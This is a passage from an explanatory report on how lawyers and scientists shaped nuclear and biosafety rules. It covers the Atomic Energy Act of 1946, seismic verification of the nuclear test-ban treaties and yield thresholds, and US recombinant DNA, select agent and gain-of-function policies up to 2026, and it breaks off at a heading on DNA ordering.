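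The committee reopened its hearing for one day, 18 October. Szilard prepared his testimony overnight and testified for two and a half hours. He also brought a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories, whose scientists had by now found specific faults in the bill. The bill directed the commission to promote science and the general welfare, but a group of scientists from several laboratories complained, "No method is provided for their enforcement." The Chicago and Oak Ridge petitioners added that the commission could use its security rules to hide policies people might want to criticize.

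The experts disagreed about the bill. Los Alamos supported it under the influence of its director, Robert Oppenheimer. When a congressman asked Oppenheimer whether he favored it, he answered that two eminent colleagues did and that he had a very high regard for them. According to Szilard, the committee took this as a yes and the physicists in the audience took it as a no. The bill's opponents won, although Haas's theory predicts that experts lose influence when they split. The opponents were better organized than the bill's scientific supporters, and the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and other large groups joined them. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some opponents talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The bill stalled in the House Rules Committee, Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support.

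### Who wrote the replacement

Szilard believed that nobody could make a good law by amending a bad bill, so the scientists needed a new bill. On 18 October, the day Szilard testified, Truman put Newman's office in charge of atomic energy legislation. Newman became counsel to a new Senate committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon of Connecticut, with Condon as its scientific adviser. Newman wrote most of the new bill with Byron Miller, the office's associate general counsel, and with help from Levi, who advised the scientists' new federation. Miller's papers include drafts of the legislation (American Institute of Physics, *Byron S. Miller papers*), and he later wrote a history of the Act for a law review (Miller 1948, *A Law Is Passed*).

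The scientists had very good legal help, but the lawyers did not work for their federation. One taught at the same university as Szilard, and the other two worked for the government and had their own reasons for disliking the War Department's bill. The federation had only a small office in Washington and one secretary.

McMahon introduced the bill on 20 December. It originally expressed the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Atomic Archive reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, complained that the bill was weak on security and gave the military too small a role. He also objected to requiring full-time commissioners, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent people. Truman sided with McMahon, and in his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946) he praised the hearings and backed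 an all-civilian commission.

The scientists won most of the civilian control they wanted. Five full-time civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission, and the first five included the physicist Robert Bacher and the lawyer David Lilienthal, who was chairman. The Act also created a committee of nine civilians, first chaired by Oppenheimer, to advise the commission on science. Its advice was not binding. In 1949 it recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The military still had a role through a liaison committee, which the Senate added after the January hearings.

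*Patents and Atomic Energy*, by Newman and Miller, describes how the Act's drafters dealt with inventions. Patent applicants have to describe a device well enough for other people to build it, so an application could show others how to make bomb material. The government had filed applications on the bomb itself, and a Navy captain assured the senators that he kept them in separate safes. The Act abolished patents on anything "useful solely" in weapons or in producing fissionable material and compensated the owners. If a device also had other uses, as a vacuum pump does, the owner lost patent rights only over its use for weapons or fissionable material. Researchers could copy a patented device such as a cyclotron for nuclear research without paying royalties, but could not sell the copy.

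### Secrecy

The scientists lost the debate over control of information. The purposes clause in McMahon's first version of the bill called for the "free dissemination of basic scientific information", according to a history of the bill by the Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge. The same clause in U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) calls for a program to control scientific and technical information while still permitting some sharing.

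McMahon's first draft left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist's *Security Classification of Information* gives two reasons why this failed. Nobody could find a workable line between the two kinds of information, because atomic science, atomic power and atomic weapons were largely inseparable. Then, in early 1946, news broke that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Congress instead created a single category, Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power.

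Lawyers call such information "born classified". Other official secrets are protected only after an official decides they need it, but a physicist's private notes about weapons are Restricted Data as soon as they are written, and remain so until the government releases them. The penalties also rose above the ten years that scientists had objected to in the May-Johnson bill. The House voted for the death penalty for unauthorized disclosure. The final Act allowed up to twenty years for passing the data to help a foreign country, and life imprisonment or death if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had gone to Washington to lobby, called the legislation "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

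The secrecy clause ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Congress replaced the Act in 1954 to let private companies build reactors, but kept the Restricted Data category. In 1979 the government used the newer Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. As a result, no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to treat an idea as classified from the moment someone has it.

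Newman, Miller and Levi were excellent drafters, but to soften the clause they needed a test that a censor could apply to a physics paper to tell science from weapons engineering, and the physicists could not supply one.

### From owning the atom to counting explosions

Many of the scientists also wanted international control. A 1946 American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and bomb-material plants, and would license and inspect the rest. The excerpts in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* describe wide support for it among scientists, officials and the public. The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States put forward. Szilard had heard Joseph Weiner, a former official, predict at a meeting in Chicago just after the war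 that no agreement involving inspection would be reached and that Russia would eventually get the bomb.

Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), published alongside Haas's work on epistemic communities, examines the experts who came next. In the late 1950s, strategists, physicists and economists at RAND, Harvard and MIT gave up on abolishing nuclear weapons and worked out ways to make their use less likely. Some took posts in the Kennedy administration. Adler argues that American negotiators and scientists carried the ideas to Soviet officials, who adopted them partly for their own reasons, and that the main result was the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. These experts could not test their theories, because no two nuclear-armed states had fought a nuclear war, so their authority rested even more on reasoning and models than the ozone chemists' did.

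The scientists also worked with lawyers. The American team that negotiated the 1963 test ban in Moscow included a chemist, Franklin Long, and two lawyers, Adrian Fisher and John McNaughton. Fisher was a former general counsel of the Atomic Energy Commission, and McNaughton was a former Harvard Law School professor.

Seismology set the limits of that treaty. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 control posts on land, plus some ships, could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. New measurements from Nevada that autumn suggested that monitors would mistake many more earthquakes for explosions than the experts had thought. Other American physicists calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a huge cavity. Only a site visit could settle a doubtful case, and the two sides could not agree on how many to allow. By early 1963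 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which could be detected without inspections, but did not ban underground tests.

### The 150-kiloton limit

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. From 31 March 1976, neither country was to test a nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applied the same limit to explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation.

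The two governments set the limit much higher than seismic monitoring required. Instruments of the time could detect explosions of a few kilotons in most places. The higher limit let both governments' weapons laboratories continue most of their work.

The drafters knew that yield would be hard to measure. Their protocol required each side to tell the other the geology of its test sites and the yields of two past explosions in each distinct area, so that both could calibrate their instruments. The governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. But the calibration data were due only when the two sides exchanged their instruments of ratification, and the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime, and for fourteen years the United States tried to check compliance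 without the data that the drafters had considered necessary.

### How a seismologist estimates yield

An explosion sends out P waves, compressions that travel through the deep Earth and reach seismographs thousands of kilometers away. Seismologists measure the height of the wave, correct for distance and take a logarithm to get the *body-wave magnitude*, m. An increase of one in m means a tenfold increase in the height of the wave. Magnitude rises with yield roughly as

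m = a + b log Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The slope b is similar from place to place, at about 0.75 to 0.8. The constant a depends on the rock around the bomb and, above all, on the mantle beneath it. Nevada sits on hot mantle that absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold mantle that transmits the waves well. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan.

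Solving the formula for yield gives

Y = 10^((m − a) / b)

If an analyst's value of a is too low by d, the estimated yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(d/b). If d is 0.35 and b is 0.75, that factor is about 2.9, so a 150-kiloton test would appear to be about 440 kilotons.

Published constants give much the same answer. The American seismologist John Murphy fitted m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y to Nevada explosions in 1981. In 1992 Frode Ringdal, Peter Marshall and Ralph Alewine, from Norway, Britain and the United States, published m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union set off its largest tests. The table shows the result of using the Nevada formula to estimate the yield of a Soviet test.

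| True yield in Kazakhstan | Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | about 170 kilotons |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | about 320 kilotons |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | about 470 kilotons |

A Soviet test at a third of the legal limit would have looked like a violation.

American government analysts knew about the difference and corrected for it, so the argument in the 1980s was over the size of the correction. An analyst who allowed for 0.20 of a true offset of 0.35 would still estimate a 150-kiloton test at nearly 240 kilotons. Individual explosions also scatter around the line, so even with perfect constants, about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would be estimated as larger.

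### Accusations of cheating

In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Many seismologists disagreed. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey had argued in *Scientific American* in 1982 that the apparent violations came from using the wrong constant. *The New York Times* reported in April 1986 that the CIA had changed its method early that year, lowering its estimates of large Soviet tests by about a fifth. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that the Soviet Union seemed to be observing a yield limit and that the pattern of its tests was consistent with 150 kilotons.

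The treaty gave American officials a clear numerical limit, but their measuring instrument needed calibration data that only the accused country could supply. Montana's patrol officers had the opposite problem, with good evidence of speed but no numerical limit to compare it with. The administration did not want to ratify the treaty until verification improved, but the calibration data due under the treaty would arrive only with ratification.

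On 28 May 1986 NRDC, the environmental group that had sued over CFCs, bypassed the governments by signing an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site and three around the Nevada one. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at NRDC, organized the American side with seismologists from the University of California, San Diego, and other universities. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Academy, had access to Mikhail Gorbachev. The first station was running in Kazakhstan by July.

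The stations recorded no Soviet nuclear tests, because Gorbachev had suspended testing in August 1985 and the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each explosion after it resumed in February 1987. They recorded earthquakes and, later, chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons that the Soviet side set off for them. These recordings showed that seismic waves travel very efficiently through Kazakhstan, which supported a larger correction to the yield estimates and meant that nearby stations could detect very small tests.

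Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts of this kind helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept foreign monitoring on their territory. The project was the first foreign monitoring they had allowed near a test site. But Gorbachev already wanted a test ban and had reasons to show openness, and the agreement bound only the two organizations that signed it. In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to cut off money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring. Congressional leaders dropped the provision that October, before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik.

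In 1988 the two governments ran their own test. Each measured an explosion at the other's site with a cable in a hole beside the bomb, recording how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. This method gave a yield of about 115 kilotons for the Soviet explosion that September, and Sykes and his colleague Göran Ekström found that the seismic estimate agreed closely. A 1990 protocol allowed each side to take such measurements on site for any test planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate finally approved the treaty, which entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

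### Twenty years of rehearsal

The Group of Scientific Experts had meanwhile been preparing for a treaty that did not yet exist. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the group in 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, to design an international system for exchanging seismic data. Governments appointed the members, most of them seismologists. Their mandate limited them to technical questions, so they could report what a network would detect but not judge whether that was good enough for a treaty. This restriction protected the group when East-West relations were at their worst, because no delegation had to fear that a technical report would commit it to a policy.

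The group ran three large trials. In 1984 stations in 37 countries measured the arrival times and sizes of seismic waves and sent the figures over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system. In 1991 participants exchanged the full recordings through four experimental data centers. The third trial began in January 1995 with a single center in Virginia, which received data continuously from the trial's main stations and published lists of events.

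Negotiations on a comprehensive ban had started the year before, so the diplomats could write a working system into the treaty. A protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 321 monitoring stations and their locations. Of these, 170 are seismic, and the others detect sound in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles. Sixteen laboratories analyze the samples. Stations send their data to a center in Vienna, which analyzes them and passes the results to every member state. Governments, rather than the center, judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and an on-site inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

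In the nuclear case, scientists had built and tested the means of verification before anyone wrote the clause that relied on it. The ozone negotiators had to settle for self-reporting. A hidden germ laboratory gives off no signal that a distant station could detect, which was one difficulty for the diplomats trying to write a biological weapons protocol in the same years.

### A ban on something undefined

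Each party to the 1996 treaty undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The negotiators deliberately left "nuclear explosion" undefined.

Weapons scientists do experiments in which a small amount of plutonium briefly sustains a chain reaction and releases energy equal to a few grams or kilograms of ordinary explosive. During the test ban negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to keep doing some of these experiments. The United States at first wanted to allow about two kilograms, Russia asked for several tons, and France wanted more than that. States without nuclear weapons objected to any allowance. Negotiators would have had to define which experiments an allowance covered, and no monitoring network could have checked a limit of two kilograms, or even of several tons. In August 1995, France and the United States came out for a ban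 with no allowance. The American government later told the Senate that it had considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably problematic.

Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the strategists in Adler's study, had given a general argument for this choice. He thought that the limits most likely to hold are simple ones that do not depend on degree. A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions of how much, where and against whom that "some gas" raises. By this reasoning, "no explosions" is a better rule than a limit of 150 kilotons, where every test near the line could start an argument about the constants used to estimate its yield. But the simple rule is harder to verify, because a country could carry out a very small explosion in a steel vessel without anyone outside noticing. Leaving "explosion" undefined also lets each government define it for itself. The US State Department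 has accused Russia of carrying out tests that produce some nuclear yield, which Russia denies.

In February 2026 a senior State Department official said that China had secretly carried out an explosive test on 22 June 2020. The organization that runs the monitoring network replied that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events that day, twelve seconds apart, but that they were too weak for its analysts to determine the cause.

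The test ban treaty is still not in force in 2026. Its drafters listed 44 states with nuclear reactors and required all of them to ratify, so any one of them can block it. The ozone negotiators, by contrast, made their 50 percent cut the default. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the test ban. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in 1999, after opponents argued that nobody could verify it and that the country might need to test its aging warheads. Nearly 180 other states have ratified.

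Even so, the network is running, because the signatories pay for it through a preparatory commission. It detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017. No other country announced a nuclear explosion from 1999 to the end of 2025. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said this would not involve nuclear explosions.

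### Numbers that are not bans

Advocates of size limits for AI systems sometimes cite nuclear thresholds as a model, but the best-known thresholds differ greatly in legal force. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the lines between harmful and beneficial uses of nuclear technology were not natural ones, and that governments settled them through political, legal and technical negotiation. Röhrlich also argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where a line lay.

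| Figure | Source | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Binding limit on American and Russian tests since 1990 |
| 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | IAEA accounting practice | No limit on possession; sets what inspectors try to detect |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime | Voluntary export guideline; binds companies through national law |
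| 500 to 5,500 km | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Binding ban on ground-launched missiles with these ranges, until 2019 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons. Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA must be able to detect in good time if a state diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material. Neither document gives a number of kilograms. The agency's technical advisers supplied one, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. Inspectors use this figure to decide how often to visit a plant and how closely to measure. It is not a legal limit. Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, over 5,000 significant quantities, and a state that diverted two kilograms to a weapon program would break the treaty.

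The International Atomic Energy Agency's 8-kilogram figure for plutonium can be physically wrong without changing anyone's legal duties. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms. In 1995 Cochran and his NRDC colleague Christopher Paine argued that a skilled designer could make a one-kiloton weapon with about 1 kilogram, and that the agency should cut its figure from 8 kilograms to 1. The agency kept the 8-kilogram figure. A lower one would have required far more inspections and, at large reprocessing plants, more accuracy than the measurements could give.

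The 25 kilograms refers to the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20 percent of that isotope. A stock enriched to 50 percent would have to weigh 50 kilograms to contain that much.

The 500-kilogram and 300-kilometer thresholds come from guidelines that seven governments adopted in 1987 and about 35 now follow. The original seven chose 500 kilograms as roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometers as a distance that would matter strategically in a small region. Members should normally refuse to export a missile that can carry that weight that far, but the guidelines do not stop any country from building one for itself. The rules on nuclear exports developed in a similar way, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted supplier countries to agree on voluntary guidelines, which they then wrote into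 their own laws. The guidelines are not a treaty, but an exporter who ignores them may go to prison under national law.

Governments can change a guideline like this more easily than a treaty. Large military drones can meet the 500-kilogram and 300-kilometer test, which made them hard for American companies to sell abroad. In July 2020, after other members had failed to agree on a change, the United States announced that it would treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers an hour as if they fell below those limits.

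## How did biologists turn laboratory safety into binding rules?

In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists wrote safety rules for their own experiments, partly in the hope that Congress would not write any, whereas nuclear physicists had gone to Washington in 1945 to get a bad bill replaced with a better one. The biologists' rules became binding because the government made following them a condition of research grants, and the United States still controls most laboratory work with genes and microbes this way.

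### A pause and a meeting

In the early 1970s researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the combination, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria toxin genes, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider issuing guidelines, and called for an international meeting. The letter had no legal force, but laboratories in the West broadly observed it.

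The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. In *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), Roger Dworkin of Indiana University, one of the four lawyers who attended, counted 82 American and 52 foreign scientists besides the six who organized it. The researchers most opposed to the work stayed away and sent an open letter accusing molecular biologists of taking over a decision that the public should share.

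Harold Green, a law professor, spoke about public policy on the first day. The other three lawyers spoke on Wednesday evening, the last night. The National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the official program, lists their subjects. Daniel Singer, a Washington lawyer whose wife, Maxine, was an organizer, covered scientists' responsibilities and the balancing of risks and benefits. Dworkin covered legal liability, insurance and workplace safety law. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania covered ways to make guidelines permanent and coordinate them between countries.

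Capron criticized the participants for avoiding the policy questions they had come to settle, but Dworkin got the stronger reaction. He told them that they might have to pay damages if their work injured someone. He thought this was elementary law, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening." He also advised them to err on the side of overregulating themselves if they wanted to avoid outside control. Time's *Doomsday* likewise described the lawyers as shattering the calm.

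A small group worked most of that night on the conference statement. Several of them told Dworkin the next day that the legal session had strongly affected both their thinking and the text, according to his account three years later. He was describing the effect of his own talk and did not identify any clause that changed. The scientists had also been telling each other since Monday that they must avoid outside control, so he may have strengthened a fear they already had.

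As far as Dworkin knew, the drafters never asked the lawyers for help with the wording. Participants received the 2,500-word statement at 8:30 on Thursday morning and had to finish voting on it by noon. People proposed amendments too fast for anyone to write them down. When someone asked for more discussion, the answer was that the language need not be perfect because the statement was not a "legal" document. The organizers revised it and sent it to NIH in May, and it became the basis for rules that NIH still enforces.

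### A condition on the money

NIH issued its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* in June 1976. They followed the Asilomar statement's main principle of matching precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good habits, to P4, a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest viruses. Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3, which depended on the bacteria used. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that survives poorly in the gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million could perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

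A scientist could trade one kind of containment for the other. To clone unsorted fragments of DNA from an adult monkey, she needed either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria. For mouse DNA, P3 with EK2 was enough, and for DNA from a bacterium that already swaps genes with *E. coli* in nature, P1 with EK1 was enough. The ranking rested on a guess that DNA from closer relatives of humans was more likely to carry something that could harm them. Nobody had measured that, but the ranking let a committee with no expertise in cancer viruses look up the containment an experiment required.

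The Guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, so an institution must follow them once it accepts the money. It must set up a biosafety committee with at least five members, two from outside the institution, and register the committee with NIH. Scientists describe their planned experiments to the committee, which checks the containment level. A few kinds of experiment also need approval from NIH itself. According to NIH (2026), the institution must report significant accidents and violations within thirty days, and some exposures to dangerous microbes immediately. NIH can suspend or end the funding of anyone who breaks the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and NIH took away some of his grants.

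An institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA work must follow the Guidelines in all such work, including projects funded by others. A company that takes no NIH money is free to ignore them. This gap was serious by 1976, when investors founded Genentech to make drugs with the new technique. From 1980 NIH let companies voluntarily submit their projects for review, and many did, but it could not punish those that did not.

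### Cambridge, Congress and Britain

The first American law to make the NIH Guidelines binding regardless of who funded the research was a city ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory there, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, the council asked for a pause in the riskier work, and the city appointed a review board of eight residents, none of them a molecular biologist. After months of testimony the board concluded that the research could go ahead with some added safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed the ordinance, which required everyone in the city to follow the Guidelines and set up a city committee to oversee them. It used the biologists' containment levels and applied them to researchers whom NIH could not regulate.

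The ordinance made scientists elsewhere fear a different law in every university town. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an independent national commission to license the research, with a majority of members from outside science, and would have let cities and states set stricter rules. Representative Paul Rogers's bill would have given the job to the federal health department. A House subcommittee held twelve days of hearings between March and September, with Maxine Singer as the first witness. The record of the hearings is the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977).

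Many biologists at first accepted that some federal law was coming and hoped it would at least override local ones, but they later organized against it. The American Society for Microbiology, under its president Harlyn Halvorson, led the lobbying, and 137 scientists at a research conference signed an open letter to Congress that June. The biologists also had new evidence from a meeting of specialists in gut infections at Falmouth, Massachusetts, the same month. The meeting's chairman wrote to NIH that the participants had agreed the standard laboratory strain could not be turned into an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy gave up his bill that autumn, and the House bills failed in 1978.

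The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the lobbyists overstated the Falmouth result. The specialists had agreed only about the risk of epidemics from one weakened strain, and some still worried about other strains and about laboratory workers who might fall ill without starting an epidemic. Her objection seems fair given the evidence in 1977. But the danger the bills were meant to address has not appeared since, and NIH relaxed the Guidelines in 1978 and exempted most experiments within a few years.

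Britain turned the same science into law. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 allowed ministers to regulate almost any workplace. Under regulations that took effect in August 1978, anyone who intended to do genetic manipulation had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace inspectorate, and an advisory group that included scientists, trade unionists and representatives of the public. The rule covered both companies and universities, and breaking it was an offense. The regulations were short because they required only notification. The advisory group recommended containment levels case by case and could change its advice as it learned more. The United States had its own workplace safety statute, which Dworkin had described at Asilomar, but the government did not use it this way.

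### The manual and the list

For work with ordinary microbes rather than recombinant DNA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH have published a manual since 1984, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL). It sorts work into four biosafety levels according to how easily an agent infects people, how it spreads, how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. Its editors say it is advisory and not a regulation.

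Other rules give the BMBL legal weight. A laboratory that handles certain dangerous agents must write a biosafety plan, and federal regulations direct it to consider the manual when writing one. Inspectors can then enforce the plan. Grants and contracts may also require laboratories to follow the manual, and a workplace inspector can use it as evidence that an employer knew about a hazard. Microbiologists can therefore change what inspectors expect by revising the manual, without asking anyone to amend a law.

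The regulations for those dangerous agents are the strictest part of the American system, and they began with a fraud case. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial culture collection. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for false statements in his order. Congress responded in 1996 with controls on shipping such organisms. After someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists in 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which also controls possession.

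The 2002 statute orders the health and agriculture departments to keep a list of "select agents" and review it at least every two years. The list has about 60 organisms and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and the smallpox virus. Anyone who holds one has to register, let the FBI check every person with access, and admit inspectors. A person who holds one without registering can face up to five years in prison, and an institution can be fined hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that no other federal biosafety regime carries enforceable legal penalties of its own.

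A case at Texas A&M University shows how binding rules differ from a grant condition. In 2006, a researcher there caught brucellosis, a disease caused by a select agent, and the university did not report it. The Sunshine Project, a small activist group, uncovered the case through public records requests. The CDC halted all of the university's select agent research in 2007, and the university paid a $1 million fine in 2008.

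The regime also has drawbacks for science. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2010 that the number of papers on select agents published per grant dollar had fallen to between a fifth and a half of its level before the new laws. Some of the drop may have come from the surge in biodefense funding after 2001, which would have produced fewer papers per dollar under any rules.

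A list of named organisms is easy to enforce because a freezer either contains anthrax or does not, but an organism's danger depends on what it can do. David Evans's laboratory at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists thought extinct, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The project was privately funded, and the laboratory published the work in 2018. Horsepox was not on the American list, so a laboratory in the United States could have done the same without registering. The list also does not help when an experimenter makes a harmless strain dangerous.

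### From review to ban

The US government tried to address that last problem with policies on experiments. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the NIH, made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. Influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for a year. In March 2012 the government adopted a policy for "dual use research of concern", meaning research that someone could readily misuse to cause harm. It applied only to projects that involved one of 15 named agents and could have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more transmissible or helping it evade a vaccine. These projects needed a review and a plan to reduce the risk.

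A 2014 policy then gave universities their own review duties. The same year, the White House stopped new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that were expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in 2017, after new guidance set out how departments should review proposals to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The health department went on to review only a handful of projects. A policy of May 2024 merged these rules and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy.

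The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for research with any biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are almost the same as the seven effects from 2012, but the new policy drops the list of agents and replaces the review with a ban.

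That made the exact wording of the old phrases matter more. When they only sent a project to a reviewer, a loose phrase meant some extra paperwork, and the reviewer could approve the harmless cases. Now the third outcome, making an agent resistant to a useful treatment, might end the career of a tuberculosis researcher who grows resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises. Whether it does depends on the second half of the test, which requires a significant negative societal consequence. The policy defines this as an event with a "substantially negative outcome", which hardly narrows it. One example it gives is a surge of hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

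Another category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that "could potentially result in" the same outcomes. This work can still be funded if a new independent board finds that it falls outside the ban. A scientist must judge whether her experiment carries a substantial risk or only a possible one, attest to the answer in writing and stop work if the answer changes. She must report research that may meet the banned definition within 24 hours. If she fails to recognize it, she can lose her grants and her eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Her institution can face the same penalties. The terms of each award must also make a false certification easier to prosecute as fraud on the government. The board may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year.

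These enforcement provisions are much stronger than the ones biologists wrote for themselves in 1976, but the policy has drafting faults. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, and a later section gives them 120. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague language will complicate matters. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for more oversight, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the aim is to chill all research on infectious disease. The government paused 40 projects in 2025, and they remain on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly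 and responds to treatment.

Rudy Stanko escaped punishment because Montana's speed law was too vague, but a biologist who lost a grant under a vague rule would have a weaker claim. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), a case about grants to artists, the US Supreme Court held that vague criteria matter less when the government is giving out money than when it is punishing people.

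Like the 1976 Guidelines, the ban also does not cover privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded work of this kind each year, while those without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to copy the system. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a statute. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will consider one.

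NIH plans to replace the Guidelines soon. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all laboratory research with biohazards, including natural disease agents, and would bind any institution that receives any NIH funding. Each institution would sign a four-year assurance of compliance instead of submitting an annual committee roster. NIH also asked how it could encourage laboratories it does not fund to comply voluntarily, and comments closed on 19 October.

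### Ordering DNA by mail

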